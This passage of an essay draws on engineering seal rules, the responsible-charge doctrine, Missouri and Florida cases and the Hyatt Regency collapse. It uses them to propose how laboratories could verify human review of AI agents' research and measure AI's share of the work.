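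The last difference between auditing and AI research is liability. When an audit report is false, the SEC can fine the firm, and Debevoise expected investors to look for ways to sue the companies that had filed Borgers's reports. Nobody outside a laboratory relies on an engineer's approval of an experiment the way investors rely on an audit report. This could change if AI developers sell shares to the public. A listed company that published a false figure for AI's share of its research might have misled investors, at least if they cared about the figure, so its lawyers would want to see the records behind each approval before the company published the figure.

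## Sealing rules in professional engineering

An audit partner signs for her staff's work after supervising them and reading enough of the files. The rule for American engineers puts more weight on what happened before the review, so an engineer usually can't seal a finished design just because she has read it, however carefully.

### What a seal certifies

The seal is a stamp, or its digital equivalent, that identifies a licensed engineer. States license engineers, and NCEES, the national council of their licensing boards, publishes model rules for states to adopt. CSI (2024), a construction-industry association, reproduces the model rule on seals, which requires an engineer to seal, sign and date final drawings, reports and calculations whenever she presents them to a client or a public agency. In doing so, she certifies that she did the work herself or that others did it under her "responsible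 charge".

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) position statement *Responsible Charge* quotes the NCEES model law, which defines the term as direct control and personal supervision of engineering work. NSPE holds that the engineer must take part from conception to completion, and must make the engineering decisions or direct the people who make them. Reviewing drawings after someone else has prepared them, without taking part in the design, doesn't count as responsible charge.

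NCEES's *Model Rules* (2022) let an engineer seal only documents that meet accepted standards and protect the public. She also may not seal a design that she neither directed nor properly reviewed, even if the design is good. Engineers call sealing such a design "plan stamping".

Engineers can be punished for improperly sealing even a sound design, because the client, the building official and the builder mostly can't check the calculations and rely on the seal. The Alabama Administrative Code requires an engineer to have enough control over the work that the client can reasonably presume she is the one providing the service. If engineers could rent out their seals, unlicensed people could design bridges, and the licensing exams would not protect the public. PDH-Pro's *Engineering Ethics in Texas*, a training company's summary of disciplinary cases, lists improper use of the seal among the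 most common violations in 2024 and 2025.

### Florida's questions

A seal doesn't show whether the engineer was in charge of the work, so a licensing board needs another way to find out. Under the rules of the Florida Board of Professional Engineers (2019), the engineer must be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions in enough detail to "leave little doubt" that she was proficient and involved. She has to show that she made the decisions and knew enough to make them, but she doesn't have to defend them as she would against an opponent.

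Under the rest of the test, in the Florida Administrative Register, the engineer should be able to explain how much control she had and how she used it. She must have been able to review the design at any time during its development, and must know the technical abilities of the people doing the work. Being their manager isn't enough, because responsible charge concerns engineering decisions.

The requirement to know people's abilities would be hard to meet with AI agents. An engineer who has worked with a junior colleague for three years knows which of his calculations to check twice. But a laboratory can replace the model behind an agent overnight, and the engineer then has to learn again where the agent goes wrong.

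Some states also put the burden of proof on the person who sealed the work. North Carolina's transport department tells engineers in its ethics training that they must be able to demonstrate responsible charge and should keep the calculations and other documents for the work (NCDOT, 2026). If a laboratory adopted the same rule, a project would count as unreviewed if its reviewer could not show evidence of the review.

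### Sealing what somebody else prepared

Engineers sometimes take over other people's work. In 2001 a Missouri builder hired an architect, Allen McInnis, who later refused to seal his plans unless the builder paid another $17,000. The builder went to an engineer, Bruce Bird, who reviewed the plans, did structural and storm-water calculations, revised the roof, moved a doorway and then sealed every page. The state board suspended Bird's licence for three years because he had not supervised McInnis.

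The Supreme Court of Missouri's *Bruce F. Bird, P.E., Respondent, v. Missouri Board of Architects* (2008) reversed the decision. Nobody claimed that the plans were substandard, and the court found nothing to suggest that Bird had failed to check and recalculate McInnis's work where appropriate. The law required Bird to have "prepared" the plans, but the court did not think this meant he had to draft each one from scratch. The court applied this reading only to work by another licensed professional. An engineer who seals the work of an unlicensed subordinate must have supervised it directly.

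An AI agent has no licence, so by this reasoning its work would presumably fall under the stricter rule, although the court wasn't considering AI. If an engineer recalculates everything in a beam design, it seems not to matter who made the first draft. That argument is less convincing for a research project, because someone who checks a finished experiment tends to ask whether it works, and may never ask whether a different experiment would have answered the question better.

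Another Missouri rule suits agents better. It applies when the original engineer becomes unavailable, or when somebody adapts a standard design to a new site. A second engineer can take responsible charge by doing all the professional work, including calculations, research into the building code and any necessary changes. She need not redo non-professional work such as drafting, but she has to show that she did the rest.

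In the earlier data-filtering example, an engineer following the Missouri rule could keep the agent's code for loading files and launching runs. But she would have to decide for herself whether bad data was the likely reason for the model's poor scores, choose the test problems and work out how large a gain would be convincing. This would use up much of the time the agent had saved, though it would take far less time than writing 6,000 lines of code.

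*Fla. Admin. Code R. 61G15-30.006* (2024) accepts computer printouts in place of manual calculations if the engineer seals them and supplies enough of the assumptions, inputs and outputs for someone to evaluate them. Another engineer can put the same loads into the same formulas and compare the answers. An AI agent's experiment is harder to evaluate this way than the output of ordinary engineering software, because the agent may have made dozens of choices between the request and the result.

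Boards have begun to write guidance on AI. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors treats AI software as a tool and says its rules don't directly ban it. In January 2026, the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors shared an NCEES statement in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying*. The statement calls for independent checks of AI output and clear documentation of methods, data and assumptions, but Idaho has not made it law.

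Guidance from the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2025) is stricter. It requires an engineer who uses AI to be able to reproduce the output without AI. The engineer should also supervise the work in progress as well as the final product, and keep records of the AI's inputs and outputs.

The reproduction rule would be awkward for an AI laboratory. If it requires only the necessary skill, the engineer who oversaw Claude's 800 error fixes at Anthropic may well satisfy it without having read any of them. If she must also be able to do the work in a realistic time, the rule excludes the work agents are most useful for.

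### An engineer who used AI

NSPE's ethics board publishes opinions on how engineers should behave, some about hypothetical cases. It has dealt with new technology before. In Case 90-6, it decided that an engineer could seal drawings made with computer-aided design software, whether she made them herself or other engineers made them under her direction and control. In Case 98-3, an engineer with no experience designing facilities bought a CD-ROM that promised point-and-click design of any project, and began offering design services. The board found this unethical because technology must not replace engineering judgement.

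NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, Case 24-2, concerns an environmental engineer who had to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and to design changes to the infrastructure at the same site. The mentor who used to check his drafts had retired. The engineer fed the client's information into AI software he hadn't used before and got a draft report and preliminary plans.

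He reviewed the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles, searching for copied phrases and adjusting some of the wording. He gave the plans only a cursory review and changed a few elements to fit the site. The client was mostly happy with the report but found misaligned dimensions in the plans, which also lacked safety features that local regulations required.

| Question | The ethics board's conclusion |
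|---|---|
| Was it ethical to have AI draft the report? | Partly. He checked it properly, but he shared the client's private information without permission and left out technical citations |
| Was it ethical to have AI draft the plans? | Using the tool was acceptable, but sealing the plans without maintaining responsible charge was not |
| Did he have to tell the client about the AI? | No, unless his contract required it, though he should consider doing so when AI plays a significant role |

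The ruling on the plans clearly counts against nominal review. The board wrote that AI-generated technical work needs at least as much scrutiny as human work. It compared using AI to directing an intern, where an engineer should set guidelines and constraints at the start and challenge the intern's recommendations.

The ruling on the report is harder to reconcile with NSPE's own definition. The engineer typed a few prompts and checked the text afterwards, yet the board found that the report had stayed under his direction and control. Perhaps the board saw writing up work as different from designing it. The client said the report seemed to have two authors. This suggests that the polished part written by the AI was mainly general background on the contaminant, while the analysis of the site, which the engineer had observed for over a year, was more his own. A laboratory could similarly distinguish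 an agent that writes up a researcher's experiment from one that designs it.

The board's conclusion on disclosure also seems inconsistent with its reasoning. It cited an earlier ruling, Case 83-3, that engineers must acknowledge significant contributions by others, and argued that AI had shaped both documents enough to warrant disclosure. But it concluded that the engineer had no duty to disclose.

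### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City fell into a crowded lobby, killing 114 people. The fourth-floor walkway had hung directly above the second-floor one, and steel rods held both up from the ceiling. In the original design, six continuous rods ran from the roof through the upper walkway to the lower one. Each walkway rested on its own nuts, so the fourth-floor connections had to carry only the fourth-floor walkway.

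The steel fabricator proposed two sets of rods instead, one from the ceiling to the upper walkway and another from the upper walkway to the lower. The lower walkway then hung from the upper one, so the fourth-floor connections had to carry both. Marshall, Pfrang and colleagues (1982), in *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse*, calculated that the change roughly doubled the load on those connections. Even the original design would have had only about 60% of the strength expected under the city's building code. As built, the walkways could barely support their own weight.

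The fabricator showed the new arrangement in its shop drawings, the detailed drawings from which it makes the parts. These carried review stamps from the contractor, the structural engineer and the architect. *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* (Rechtien, 2014) reports that, for the structural engineer's stamp, a technician at the engineering firm had checked sizes and materials. Neither Daniel Duncan, who ran the project from day to day, nor Jack Gillum, whose seal was on the structural drawings, had reviewed the shop drawings. The firm's own policy required a closer check of connections like these, because the failure of one could bring down the whole structure. Duncan had also approved the change to the rods and vouched for its safety without doing the work needed to confirm it.

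Nobody had properly designed the connection. According to the Missouri Court of Appeals' *Duncan v. Missouri Bd. for Architects, Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors* (1988), Duncan testified that he intended the fabricator to design it. The fabricator took his drawings to mean that the engineers had already designed it. Similarly, an engineer in a laboratory could easily assume that the AI reviewer had checked an experiment's statistics, when the laboratory had set it up to look only for bugs and security flaws.

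Gillum argued that customary practice entitled him to rely on the fabricator for the connections. The custom existed, and the fabricator had engineers who could have designed them. But the court held that Gillum, as the structural engineer, had become responsible for the entire engineering project by sealing the plans, including connections, "whether he in fact designs them himself or not." The court upheld the state board's decision to revoke both men's licences and the firm's certificate.

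The engineers also objected that the state couldn't discipline them over the design of the rods, because the rods hadn't failed. Rechtien explains that the court considered causation irrelevant in a disciplinary case. A board can therefore punish an engineer for sealing work she didn't review, even if it can't prove that the missing review hurt anyone. Such harm would be very hard to prove for most experiments.

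The court also treated the firm's failure to follow its own checking policy as evidence of negligence. Rechtien concludes that having a policy and ignoring it may be worse than having none. If an AI company promises a full reading of every change to its training code and fails to do it, a court could use the promise against it, so its lawyers may prefer a vaguer promise of "human oversight". A regulator would have to specify the minimum level of review itself to prevent this.

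### Questioning a researcher

Florida's test would be easy to try on the engineer who approved the agent's filtering experiment. An evaluator could question her for 45 minutes about the decisions the result depends on, without the agent or its report to help her.

| Question | What she could say if she had read only the agent's summary |
|---|---|
| Why did you suspect the data and not the training settings? | That the agent suspected it |
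| Which files did the filter remove, and did that change the test? | Very little |
| How many filters did the agent try? | However many the summary mentioned |
| What score would have convinced you that the filter didn't help? | A number she made up on the spot |

Unlike time records, a few questions could probably show whether an engineer thought about the experiment or only left the page open.

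They could also expose an engineer who had excellent time records because she had read all thirty of the agent's changes, but who never noticed that the changes together made the test easier.

The most useful answer for measuring AI's share of the work might be an honest "the agent suggested it, and I agreed." An engineer who says this and then explains the agent's reasoning well has shown that she understood the decision but didn't make it. Florida's test requires her to have done both. On Epoch's scale, her answer is evidence that the agent led the work (AL4) rather than working under her close direction (AL3).

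An engineer who knows about the interview in advance can study the night before, perhaps with notes that the agent wrote for her, and her answers would then show what she knew that day, not what she knew when she approved the work. Evaluators should therefore choose projects at random and ask within a few days of approval. Asking six months later would be unfair, since people forget the details of work they did well. Some people also explain themselves badly under pressure, which is a good reason to keep Florida's rule that nobody has to argue as if against an opponent.

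The interviews mainly take up the evaluator's time. If she needs three hours to learn enough about an experiment to ask good questions, and then talks with the engineer for 45 minutes, each interview takes 4.5 hours of their combined time. A laboratory that ran 200 experiments a month would need 900 hours to cover them all, but only 90 to cover a random 20. Reading 20 experiments in full would take about 300 hours. The interviews take less time because they test whether somebody else did the reading, and for the same reason they are a poor way to find faults in the experiments.

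A sample of 20 gives only a rough estimate. If engineers had understood half of the month's experiments, about ten of the 20 interviews would go well, give or take two. But several months of results would be fairly informative. An engineer who knows that somebody may ask her about any approval also has a reason to read the work before approving it. Bodkin and colleagues, as the title of their paper suggests, propose comprehension audits for a similar purpose in AI research.

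Finding evaluators who can do this is the harder requirement. A licensing board can call on experienced engineers who share a building code and textbook methods. The people best able to question a researcher about a new training method probably work at the same laboratory or at a competitor. Embedded evaluators would have access, but some of them would need to be strong researchers.

### Responsible for work that AI led

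The Missouri Supreme Court described the sealing law as a rule that assigns personal responsibility. Bird became responsible for every page he sealed, including those that McInnis and his associates had drawn. Gillum was responsible for a connection that he had neither designed nor checked. In both cases the seal established who was accountable, but it would not have reliably shown who did the work.

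The same is true of the "Signed-off-by" line on a Linux patch, and would be true of any seal that laboratories invented for research. A seal can completely hide AI's part in the work. Under NSPE's ruling on disclosure in Case 24-2, the engineer could properly have sealed AI-drafted plans without telling his client that AI was involved, if he had kept responsible charge.

An outsider learns more from knowing that an engineer was in responsible charge than from seeing her seal. An engineer who set the constraints, made or directed the main decisions and supervised the work from the start has directed it closely, and AL3 would be a reasonable rating for her project. But her seal looks just like Gillum's, so a laboratory would need separate evidence, such as the agent's saved conversations or an interview, before it moved a project down from AL4.

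NSPE holds that people who design, deploy or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. The public could then hold someone responsible when an experiment goes wrong, and that person could lose their licence. This would not reduce the amount of work that agents do. If an engineer can't answer questions about an experiment she sealed, her name should stay on it because she accepted responsibility for it, but the laboratory should still count the experiment as AI's work.
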